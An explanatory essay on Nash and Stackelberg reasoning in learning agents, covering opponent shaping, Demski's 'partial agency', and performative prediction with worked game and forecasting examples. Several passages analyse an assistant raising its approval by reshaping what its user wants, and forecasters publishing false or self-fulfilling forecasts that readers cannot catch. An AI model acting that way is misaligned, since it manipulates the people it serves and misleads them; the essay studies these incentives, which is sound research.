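# Nash and Stackelberg Reasoning in Learning Agents, and When Shaping Other Learners Becomes Manipulation

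## Agents that hold others fixed and agents that lead them

Nash reasoning and Stackelberg reasoning are two ways for an agent to choose an action when its results also depend on other agents. Under Nash reasoning, the agent takes the others' behaviour as given and looks for the best reply to it. Under Stackelberg reasoning, the agent expects the others to adjust to its choice and takes that adjustment into account when choosing. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published his account of a market with a leading firm in 1934, and the mathematician John Nash published his equilibrium concept in 1950.

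The distinction matters more for learning systems because they change as they interact. A program that trains alongside other programs, or on people's reactions, can learn behaviour that succeeds because of what it teaches them. Choosing behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns is called opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a partner. It can lead selfish agents to cooperate, but it can also let one agent exploit another. When the other learner is a person, shaping starts to look like manipulation. Whether it is manipulation depends on details that take a little game theory to explain.

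### Best responses, leaders and followers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's strategies. With two players, x₁ and x₂ are the strategies, and V₁(x₁, x₂) and V₂(x₁, x₂) are the payoffs. A strategy can be a single move or a policy, π(action | observations), which is the rule an agent uses to choose actions given what it has observed.

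A best response is the strategy that pays a player most, given the strategies of the others:

BR₂(x₁) = argmax over x₂ of V₂(x₁, x₂)

where "argmax" picks out the value that makes the expression largest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

x₁* = BR₁(x₂*) and x₂* = BR₂(x₁*)

In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and best-responds. The leader therefore solves a different problem:

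leader's strategy = argmax over x₁ of V₁(x₁, BR₂(x₁))

The resulting pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff from it is the Stackelberg value. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the two definitions together. When the follower has several equally good replies, they judge the leader's strategy by the reply that is worst for the leader. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual way to find the equilibrium, backward induction, in which one works out the follower's best response to every move the leader could make, then picks the move that turns out best for the leader. This can be easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, where each side's best response depends on the other's and there is no obvious side to start from.

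The game of Chicken is a small example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. The game has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities. In the third, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. Going straight and swerving then both yield −0.1 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change. A leader can instead commit to going straight. The follower then swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10, and the leader gets 1 rather than −0.1.

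### Learning in small steps

Learning agents usually move towards a best response in small steps instead of computing it outright. An agent's policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. The simplest agents below have five, while a large neural network has millions or more. The gradient of the payoff lists how much the payoff would change for a small increase in each parameter. A gradient learner repeatedly plays, estimates the gradient, and moves its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its payoff.

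With a second learner around, the payoff depends on both sets of parameters. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced the shaping method LOLA, give the standard baseline, which they call the naive learner:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

Here δ is a small step size. The other agent's parameters θ₂ appear in the formula as a constant. By the next step θ₂ has usually changed, and the naive learner treats the new value as a constant too. It therefore adapts to changes in other agents without ever accounting for how they will respond to it.

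Treating the other player as fixed can go wrong even in a tiny game. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two players control one number each, x and y, and receive payoffs −xy and xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. In a naive step of size α, each player improves its payoff against the other's last position, but together they move to (x − αy, y + αx), which multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α². With a step size of 0.1, they spiral outward indefinitely, getting about 0.5% further from the equilibrium with each step.

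### Demski's reading of Nash equilibrium

Most textbooks present the Nash equilibrium as the natural notion of rational play. Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, treats it as something peculiar that calls for an explanation. In the opening post Demski writes the equilibrium condition for a single agent as

a* = argmax over a of f(a, a*)

where a* is the agent's mixed strategy and f its payoff. The strategy enters twice. Through the first argument it affects the payoff directly, by way of what the agent's moves bring about; he calls this the causal channel. Through the second it affects the payoff because the other players know the strategy and act on that knowledge, which he calls the "acausal" channel, with the quotation marks. The agent maximizes over the first argument and treats the second as given. The equilibrium is then a fixed point,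 a strategy that is the best choice when everyone already expects it.

In Chicken, an agent that holds the other driver's behaviour fixed misses a possible gain. If one driver moves from the mixed equilibrium by going straight 20% of the time rather than 10%, and the other driver's behaviour stays the same, the first driver's payoff is still −0.1. But a driver who knows about the 20% now expects −1.2 from going straight and −0.2 from swerving, and so swerves every time. This raises the bolder driver's payoff from −0.1 to 0.2. The whole gain comes from the other driver's response, so an agent that ignores that response cannot find it. Demski makes the same point, that one can win at Chicken by going straight more often than is rational within a single round.

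Put the follower's best response in the second slot, so that f(a, b) is the agent's payoff from playing a against someone who has best-responded to b, and the two kinds of reasoning differ by one letter. The Nash agent looks for an a* that maximizes f(a, a*) over a. The Stackelberg leader maximizes f(a, a). In calculus the difference is one term. Fiez and colleagues have the leader follow the total derivative of its objective, which for payoffs is

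dV₁/dx₁ = ∂V₁/∂x₁ + (∂V₁/∂x₂) · (dBR₂/dx₁)

The first term is the direct effect of the leader's strategy, and the second is its indirect effect through the follower's response. A naive learner uses only the first term to update its strategy.

The phrase "stop-gradient", which Demski credits to a colleague, comes from machine-learning software, where it means an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing how to improve, even though the quantity depends on what is being changed. Letcher and colleagues use one literally in their LookAhead agent, which predicts the other player's next learning step and optimizes against the predicted result. They put the stop-gradient on the prediction, so the agent's update ignores how its own choices could make that step more favourable. LOLA removes the stop-gradient. An agent can therefore predict how another will change without being able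 to steer the change.

This reading depends heavily on the premise that the others know the agent's strategy. If the oncoming driver has no way of learning how often this one goes straight, this driver's strategy can't influence the other's, and a Nash player loses nothing by treating the other's strategy as fixed. Demski says explicitly that he is drawing out what the Nash model assumes. The premise is often roughly true of learning agents, since each encounters the other's policy repeatedly.

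### Why "partial" agency, and why it covers manipulation

Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others that also affect the result. His examples include the Nash player, an agent that cares only about the current round, and a forecaster that adjusts its beliefs to fit the world but never changes the world to fit its beliefs. He also includes respecting an off button and not manipulating humans, which come from the study of corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off.

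The post gives that last example in half a sentence, without spelling out the reasoning. An assistant whose payoff is its user's approval can raise that payoff by doing better work or by changing what the user approves of. If it improves its work and takes the user's standards as given, it has a stop-gradient on the user, much as a Nash player has one on the other player's knowledge. Not manipulating people then looks like passing up an available way to raise the payoff.

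Demski also notices that people want opposite things from this. Researchers who hope to see agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma tend to remove barriers to full agency, and researchers who want an agent to leave its off button and its users' values alone try to add them. The channel is the same in both projects, which is a reason to doubt that use of it could be the whole of what makes an agent manipulative. (Accounts of manipulation variously ask for incentive, intent, covertness or harm.)

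He offers all of this tentatively, warning at the start of the post about "very rough intuitions" and ending by calling the concept "probably confused", partly because it makes little sense to call an agent partial for declining to tamper with its own reward. The same caveat applies to the manipulation example. An agent that values people's own judgement gives up nothing by leaving it alone, so "partial" should be reserved for an agent that would get a higher payoff by steering people but does not optimize in that direction. Whether such an agent would stay partial is a separate question, and Demski argues that selection produces partial agents by default.

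### Actions, policies and ways of learning

"Holding the other agent fixed" can mean several things, and the prisoner's dilemma separates them well. Two players each cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent that plays one round and holds the other's action fixed will defect, because defecting gets it 0 rather than −1 against a cooperator and −2 rather than −3 against a defector. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Leading with a single move does not help, because the follower defects whatever the leader has done.

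In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The simplest policies depend only on the previous round, and five probabilities describe them completely: the chance of cooperating at the start, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including permanent defection by both players, which gives each −2 a round, and tit-for-tat by both, which gives each −1.

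When a naive learner plays 100 rounds against a fixed tit-for-tat policy, constant defection earns it 0 in the first round and −2 in each of the other 99, for a total of −198. Constant cooperation earns it −100. The payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) covers the whole episode, so it includes the other player's retaliation, and the gradient reflects it. The word "naive" is misleading because a naive learner in a repeated game does optimize through the other player's reactions within an episode. It holds fixed only the policy that produces them.

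That assumption can be perfectly correct within an episode. In the experiments where Foerster and colleagues estimate gradients from play, policies stay fixed during an episode and are updated between episodes. Their real-world example is a fleet of self-driving cars that gathers data under one policy and later receives a retrained one. The assumption fails from one episode to the next. If the tit-for-tat player is also a learner, constant defection gives it a reason to stop opening with cooperation after its next update. That change would lower the defector's later rewards, but the defector's own gradient does not account for this effect.

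An agent can also treat the other agent's policy as changing and hold fixed only the way the other learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) built such an agent from a small language model in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They adopt a distinction from earlier work between history, which covers the current episode, and context, which covers events across episodes. Tit-for-tat needs only history, but an agent needs context to infer how the other player learns. In their experiments, a naive language model receives the rules and the last pair of moves, and it updates after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaping agent also receives a running tally of outcomes over five such episodes, and it updates once at the end to raise its total reward over all five. Its reward therefore depends partly on how the other model has changed by the fifth episode, though it cannot alter the procedure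 by which that model updates.

It can also be a mistake to hold the other agent's way of learning fixed. Basic LOLA assumes that the other agent takes a naive learning step, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

The boundary between a policy and a way of learning is also less firm than these set-ups suggest. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which condition on everything so far in the episode, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model trained against many randomly drawn players with one-round memory, without being told which one it faced, learned to infer its opponent's habits during play and shift to a best response before the episode ended. Its parameters did not change during the episode, so it was learning about its opponent while following a single fixed policy. Weis and colleagues describe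 agents in their full training mix as naive learners on the fast timescale of the episode and learning-aware on the slow timescale of parameter updates. A claim that an agent holds another's policy fixed therefore needs to specify a timescale.

### Four questions for every case

An agent may hold fixed the other agent's action, its policy, its way of learning, or none of these. To tell which, we have to look at how the agent computes its improvements, because its behaviour alone can mislead. For example, a naive learner that cooperates with tit-for-tat looks as cooperative as an agent that is shaping its partner to cooperate.

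A leader can influence a follower through a commitment that the follower sees. A shaping agent influences another learner through the experience that the other learns from, and an assistant might influence its user by changing what the user wants.

The obvious baseline for judging how the influenced party fares is what that party would have got if the agent had simply best-responded. By that measure, being led can leave a party worse or better off. In Chicken, the driver who faces a bolder opponent drops from −0.1 to −0.2. A player who learns to cooperate because the other has committed to tit-for-tat gets −1 a round, where mutual defection would have given −2.

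Another question is whether that party can notice and respond. The driver in Chicken knows what the other is doing and still has no better reply than to swerve, so noticing may be of little use when nothing can be done. The naive language model in the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues receives only the rules and the last pair of moves, so it cannot distinguish an opponent that is steering it from one that is just playing.

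## A firm that moves first: what leading gains and what it requires

Stackelberg's own subject was a market with two sellers, and it is still the easiest place to see what a leader gains. Suppose two firms sell the same product and choose only how much to make, q₁ and q₂. The price is 120 − q₁ − q₂, so every extra unit from either firm lowers the price for both. Production costs nothing. Firm 1 then earns

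V₁ = q₁ · (120 − q₁ − q₂)

and firm 2 earns the same with the roles swapped.

If firm 1 takes q₂ as fixed, its best response is to make 60 − q₂/2. Firm 2's best response is 60 − q₁/2, so both firms are best-responding only when each makes 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1600. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, which economists also call the Cournot outcome.

Now suppose firm 1 chooses first, and firm 2 sees that choice before making its own. Firm 1 can replace q₂ with firm 2's reply, 60 − q₁/2, so its earnings become q₁ · (60 − q₁/2). These peak when firm 1 produces 60. Firm 2 then produces 30, the price falls to 30, and firm 1 earns 1800 while firm 2 earns 900.

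The leader's derivative shows where the extra 200 comes from:

dV₁/dq₁ = (120 − 2q₁ − q₂) + (−q₁) · (−½)

A naive learner uses only the first bracket, which is zero at 40/40, so it stops there. The second term is +20 at that point, because each extra unit from firm 1 leads firm 2 to make half a unit less, and each unit firm 2 withdraws adds 40 to firm 1's earnings. The leader therefore keeps expanding until 60/30, where the first bracket is −30 and the second term is +30, so the two cancel.

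Firm 1 gains 200, while firm 2 loses 700. Buyers also benefit, since they get 90 units at a price of 30 instead of 80 units at 40. Firm 1 does this only by choosing its own output, which firm 2 fully observes. Firm 2 has no false beliefs and its payoff function hasn't changed, so being led can cost a firm a lot of money without any deception.

With other numbers, too, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower always has a single best response. The follower may do better or worse. Fiez and colleagues restate this known result and also simulate a less symmetrical duopoly, with a price of 100 minus total output and unit costs of 5 for firm 1, the leader, and 2 for firm 2. By their formulas, leading raises firm 1's profit from about 940 to 1058 and cuts firm 2's from about 1133 to 676. Their simulated profits differ from these by less than 3%, perhaps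 because they add noise to every learning step.

### Commitment, observation and response

Firm 1 gets its 1800 only if it commits to its output, firm 2 observes that output, and firm 2 responds to it.

| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1600 | 1600 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 1800 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 45 | 2025 | 1350 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 1200 | 800 |

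Firm 1 has to commit to making 60 because 60 is not its best response to 30. Once firm 2 has settled on 30, firm 1 would earn 2025 by cutting back to 45. If firm 2 expects that cut, it will make more than 30 in the first place, and following this reasoning to its end brings both firms back to 40. Leading therefore works only if firm 1 can't cut back later, or if firm 2 is sure that it won't.

The last row covers the other two conditions. Firm 2 may stay at 40 because it cannot see what firm 1 is making, or because it sees and refuses to move. In both cases firm 1's attempt to lead leaves it with 1200, less than it had at the start. Refusing costs firm 2 only 100, compared with cutting to 30, and it costs firm 1 600. In a market that repeats, firm 2 might consider that a fair price for driving firm 1 back to 40, in which case firm 2 is the one doing the leading. (If both firms commit to 60,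 the price is zero and neither earns anything.)

*The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to a range of actions and remain free to choose within it. When the available ranges are intervals that divide up the leader's options, the leader's payoff lies between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. Under more general arrangements, it can fall below the lowest Cournot payoff, so a leader with some power to commit may end up worse off than one with none.

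### How much commitment Chicken takes

In Chicken, a very small commitment can change the follower's behaviour. With the same payoffs as before, a follower who knows that the other driver goes straight with probability p expects a payoff of −p from swerving and 1 − 11p from going straight. If p is above 0.1, its value in the mixed equilibrium, the follower should swerve every time.

The leader then never crashes and earns p on average. At p = 11%, it earns 0.11 and the follower gets −0.11, barely worse than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium. But the leader's payoff rises with p, so a leader that maximizes it will go straight every time and earn 1, leaving the follower with −1. The follower is hurt here more by the leader maximizing its payoff than by the leader moving first.

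The commitment also works differently here than in the duopoly. Once one driver is going straight and the other is swerving, neither wants to change, so the leader is not tempted to back out later. More generally, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in two-player games with finitely many moves, leaving aside certain ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single move, that move and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. In such games the leader's commitment selects the equilibrium it prefers. Firm 1, by contrast, can choose from a continuous range of outputs, and its commitment takes the market to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

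Observation matters more in Chicken than in the duopoly because the penalty for a mistake is larger. If both drivers commit to going straight before either sees the other's commitment, each gets −10.

### Why a leader may need to randomize

Committing to a single move can be a mistake. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match commits to heads. The other shows tails, and the leader loses 1 every time. At the Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, at random, and averages 0, so committing to heads leaves the leader 1 worse off and the follower 1 better off.

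The leader can avoid the loss by committing to show heads and tails with equal probability. The follower then knows the probabilities but not which side the leader will show, so it has nothing to exploit. With any other probabilities, the leader loses on average. If it shows heads 60% of the time, for example, the follower always shows tails and the leader averages −0.2.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove the general result that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves. The leader also does at least as well as in that game's correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. In most games the leader's payoff is a single number, but it can be a range when the follower has several equally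 good replies, and the comparison is then between sets of payoffs. The result gives the follower no similar guarantee. It also assumes that the follower can observe the probabilities in the leader's strategy, which in practice means watching the leader for a long time while those probabilities stay the same.

### The slower learner can lead

A learning agent can commit to a strategy simply by changing it slowly. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for decision rules that people adapt to, such as spam filters and credit scores. Earlier work nearly always treated the decision-maker as the leader, who deploys a rule that people respond to at once. In the paper's model, both sides learn over time, and their relative speed determines who leads.

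If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to find the emails that get past it, so its designer should plan for their best response. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's results for the week depend almost entirely on the retrained filter. The spammers are then the leaders, and it makes sense for them to choose the email that provokes the most favourable retraining. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-share drivers who occasionally log off together, wait for the platform's pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and return once prices have surged.

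The proof requires a large gap in speed and assumes that the people are no-regret learners, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. When people lead, the hindsight comparison includes the decision-maker's reaction to each action. This assumption matters because slowness alone does not make an agent a leader. In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 adjusts its output once a year by the naive term alone, while firm 2 adjusts daily and always reaches its best response. The naive term becomes 60 − 1.5q₁, which is zero at 40, so firm 1 ends up at the same output as it would if it were not slower. To lead, it has to judge each output by what it earns after firm 2 has responded.

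Following is sometimes better than leading, and not only in games like matching pennies. In one example from Zrnic and colleagues, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features. People can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted scores without changing the true outcome. With B = 2 and a true weight vector of length 1, when the decision-maker leads, its loss above the unavoidable noise is 0.4, and people raise their scores by 0.4 on average. When people lead, the decision-maker's extra loss falls to 0.25 and people's gain rises to 0.5.

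Both sides benefit when people lead, because leading gives them a reason to limit how far they shift their features. They shift them by only 1, since a larger shift would make the decision-maker discount those features so heavily that their scores would fall. When they follow, they have no such reason and use the whole budget of 2. In this example, the Nash equilibrium is the same as the outcome when the decision-maker leads, so the decision-maker gains from being led, relative to the baseline of simple best responses.

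The effect depends on the size of people's budget. In the regression example, the order of play makes no difference when the budget is 1 or less. Zrnic and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. With a budget of 2, both sides did better when people led if 10% or 50% of cases belonged to the favourable class, but not if 90% did.

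### Learning rules for a leader

Fiez and colleagues build the difference in speed into the learning rule. In their duopoly simulation, the leader's step size at step k is 1/k and the follower's is 1/k^(2/3), so by the thousandth step the follower's step size is ten times the leader's. The leader follows the full derivative, while the follower learns naively. The method reached the Stackelberg equilibrium in that market, but Fiez and colleagues warn that outside zero-sum games it can settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

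Leading also requires information that a real competitor would rarely have. To calculate how the follower will respond, the leader needs the second derivatives of the follower's payoff. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement with a method called Hi-C. The leader makes a small random change to its strategy, keeps the changed strategy fixed while the follower adapts, and only then checks its own payoff and updates.

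The duopoly shows why the waiting matters. Starting from 40/40, suppose firm 1 tests outputs of 42 and 38. If it checks its earnings immediately, while firm 2 is still making 40, it earns 1596 both times and concludes that there is nothing to gain. If it waits for firm 2 to adjust, to 39 in the first test and 41 in the second, it earns 1638 and 1558. The difference of 80 over 4 units of output gives a slope of +20, which equals the response term, so firm 1 can measure how firm 2's response affects its own earnings without knowing anything about firm 2's payoff.

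Loftin and colleagues ran Hi-C against an ordinary naive learner in a market where the price was 50 minus total output and each unit cost 1 to produce. Over 32 runs, it converged to the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the leader producing 24.5 units and earning about 300, and the follower producing 12.25 units and earning about 150. At the Nash equilibrium, each would earn about 267. The follower improved its own payoff at every step, given what it saw, but still earned over 40% less than it would have against another naive learner. Such a follower sees the leader's output but cannot tell when the leader is testing it.

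Hi-C's guarantee depends on the follower settling quickly enough relative to how long the leader holds each commitment. If the follower's payoff is nearly flat around its best response, it may look settled while it is still drifting, and the leader will misjudge the value of its own strategy. The leader therefore must know roughly how fast the follower learns, or assume the slowest plausible rate, to choose how long to wait.

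So far, the roles of leader and follower have been fixed in advance. Loftin and colleagues also let two identical learners choose their roles. Each learner leads or follows for a stretch, records its average payoff, and adjusts its probability of leading next time. They leave open in which games the roles will settle. In an abstract for a talk, von Stengel suggests that settling is hard because both players tend to want the same role. Both firms in the duopoly would rather lead, while both players in matching pennies would rather follow if the leader has to commit to a single move.

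## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

A published forecast can meet all three conditions for leading: the forecaster commits to a number, people see it, and they respond. When a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, some readers withdraw their money and a run becomes more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and so many take it that it becomes congested.

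In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this feedback put economic forecasting beyond the reach of theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose publishing the probability p makes the true probability R(p). If R has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal where R(p) = p, so at least one forecast is still correct after everyone has read it, though a forecaster might not choose to publish that one.

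### Stable and optimal forecasts

The term "performative prediction" comes from machine learning, where Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out what it could mean for a model to be good when using it changes the data. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and Risk(θ, D) is the model's expected loss on data from D. They define:

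performatively stable: θ_S = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

performatively optimal: θ_O = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we evaluate each model on the data that its own use would produce. The formulas have the same form as f(a, a*) and f(a, a), but they minimize a loss (hence "argmin") instead of maximizing a payoff.

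When people adapt to a classifier, the optimal model is a Stackelberg equilibrium, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. In a post on stop-gradients, Treutlein and Hudson define the Nash case precisely with a small game. One player picks a forecast p to get the best score given the true probability q, and the other picks q to match R(p), the probability that results from forecast p. The Nash equilibria are exactly the forecasts that come true, provided the scoring rule rewards honest reports from a forecaster who can't influence the outcome. If the forecaster moves first, the result is the optimal forecast.

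In general, a stable model need not be accurate. A linear model may fit the data its predictions produce better than any other linear model would, and still fit badly. Stability and accuracy coincide here because the forecaster can publish any probability.

### Why a forecaster would publish zero

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high number fill their tanks early, so the true probability becomes

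q = 0.1 + 0.6p

The forecaster's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it doesn't. Its expected loss is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster knew q exactly, and it is largest when q is 0.5.

A forecaster that retrains on last week's results publishes the probability it just observed. If it first publishes 0.5, the true probability becomes 0.4, so it publishes 0.4 next, then 0.34, then 0.304. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.25. The forecasts settle there because publishing 0.25 makes the true probability 0.25.

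| Published p | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |

Substituting for q gives an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.40p − 0.20p², which rises throughout the range from p = 0 to p = 1. A forecaster that optimizes through the response therefore reports 0, even though its own model of the response implies a true probability of 0.1. The error adds only 0.01 to its expected loss, while the calmer weekend reduces that loss by 0.0975.

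The derivative has the same two parts as the leading firm's:

d(loss)/dp = 2(p − q) + 0.6 · (1 − 2p)

At 0.25 the direct part is zero, so a forecaster that holds the response fixed stops there. The response part is +0.3, so a forecaster that counts it goes lower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing loss through the direct part "learning" and reducing it through the response part "steering". Switching from 0.25 to 0 would have raised the loss by 0.0625 if the true probability had stayed at 0.25. But the switch also lowers the true probability to 0.1, which takes 0.15 off the loss.

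The town is better off with the false forecast, because it has fewer shortages. But suppose the same numbers described a charity appeal, where p is the published chance of reaching the target and donors are more willing to give when success looks likely. The loss would be the same, so the forecaster would again publish 0, and the appeal's chance of reaching its target would fall from 25% to 10%.

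Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the loss is well-behaved and the response is weak. In the petrol example, their bound only places the two forecasts within 0.6 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal. If we change the example slightly, so that the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining always ends at 0.5, the only accurate forecast. Its expected loss is 0.25, the highest of any forecast the forecaster could publish, while publishing either 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.2.

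### Other scoring rules have the same problem

Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether another proper rule would keep a forecaster honest when its forecasts do affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief after publication.

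A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best report when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. No such rule makes the accurate report optimal for every response. For any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some response with a slope below 1 and no other fixed point makes a false report score better than the accurate one. If the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and accurate. There are exceptions, such as a weak response whose fixed point is exactly 0.5 under squared error, but they vanish if the response changes slightly.

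The optimal report can differ from the fixed point even when the forecast has only a weak effect on the outcome. With q = 0.2 + 0.2p, the fixed point is still 0.25, but the optimal report is about 0.167, which makes the true probability about 0.233.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post by Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. A trader who owns many securities that pay out if an event happens will buy a few more at a small loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the securities the trader already owns. A scored forecaster has a stake in the outcome for the same reason.

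With only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the world responds to the forecast can choose a scoring rule that makes the optimal report as close to honest as desired. But as the tolerated error shrinks, the rule must penalize a mistake at some probabilities exponentially more than the same mistake at others, so a model trained on it might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, every rule leaves some error, and for weak responses this error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the response.

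Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly drawn linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the optimal report was on average 0.10 away from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. The simulations show that large errors don't require a specially chosen example, but they use toy responses, and nobody knows how the slopes compare with those of real audiences.

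### Choosing which forecast comes true

Several different forecasts may each come true if published, so requiring accuracy would not determine which one the forecaster publishes. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the worry that a machine built only to predict well could still select among self-fulfilling forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run with three fixed points: if a newspaper's AI publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, that becomes the true probability of a run. The expected squared errors of these forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster that minimizes expected loss but publishes only accurate forecasts could therefore choose either 10% or 90%, though depositors would prefer 10%. Without the restriction to accurate forecasts, it does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the run 94.6% likely and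 reduces the expected loss to 0.054.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that any symmetric, strictly proper rule favours whichever accurate forecast is furthest from 50%. An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome. One of the paper's examples subtracts the squared error and adds a bonus of 1 if the event happens, so an accurate forecast of p scores p² on average. A forecaster with no influence over the event can't affect the bonus, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. In the bank example, this rule gives the 90% forecast an average score of 0.81 and the 10% forecast 0.01.

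Readers would have trouble noticing this. If a forecaster keeps publishing 0 and petrol runs out on one weekend in ten, anyone who keeps a record can see the error. The record of a forecaster that has selected the 90% bank run shows no error, because runs follow its 90% forecasts 90% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. To discover that a 10% forecast would also have been accurate, someone would have to publish it or know how depositors respond.

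### Taking the response as given

If the forecaster treats the true probability as fixed when it chooses its report, it gains nothing from a false report and has no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the forecasts such a forecaster has no incentive to change are exactly the fixed points.

Reaching one takes further conditions. Repeated retraining converges from any starting point if the slope of the response stays between −1 and 1 by a fixed margin. For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues require εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves. In the petrol example this ratio is 0.6 · 2/2 = 0.6, so 60% of the gap remains after each round.

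Small gradient steps can converge when full retraining does not. If q = 1 − p, a forecaster that starts at 0.2 and retrains fully will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, while one that moves a little towards each observed result will approach 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson's guarantee for small steps holds if the slope at the fixed point is below 1, even if it is steeply negative, and the forecaster starts close enough to that point.

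The way the forecaster learns also matters. A forecaster that adjusts its forecast towards each observed result treats the outcome as given. If it instead tries many forecasts and keeps a running average of the score each one earned, those averages include the effect of people's response to each forecast. In the petrol example, it will learn to publish 0 without any model of how drivers behave. The Hi-C leader discovered its follower's response in the duopoly in the same way.

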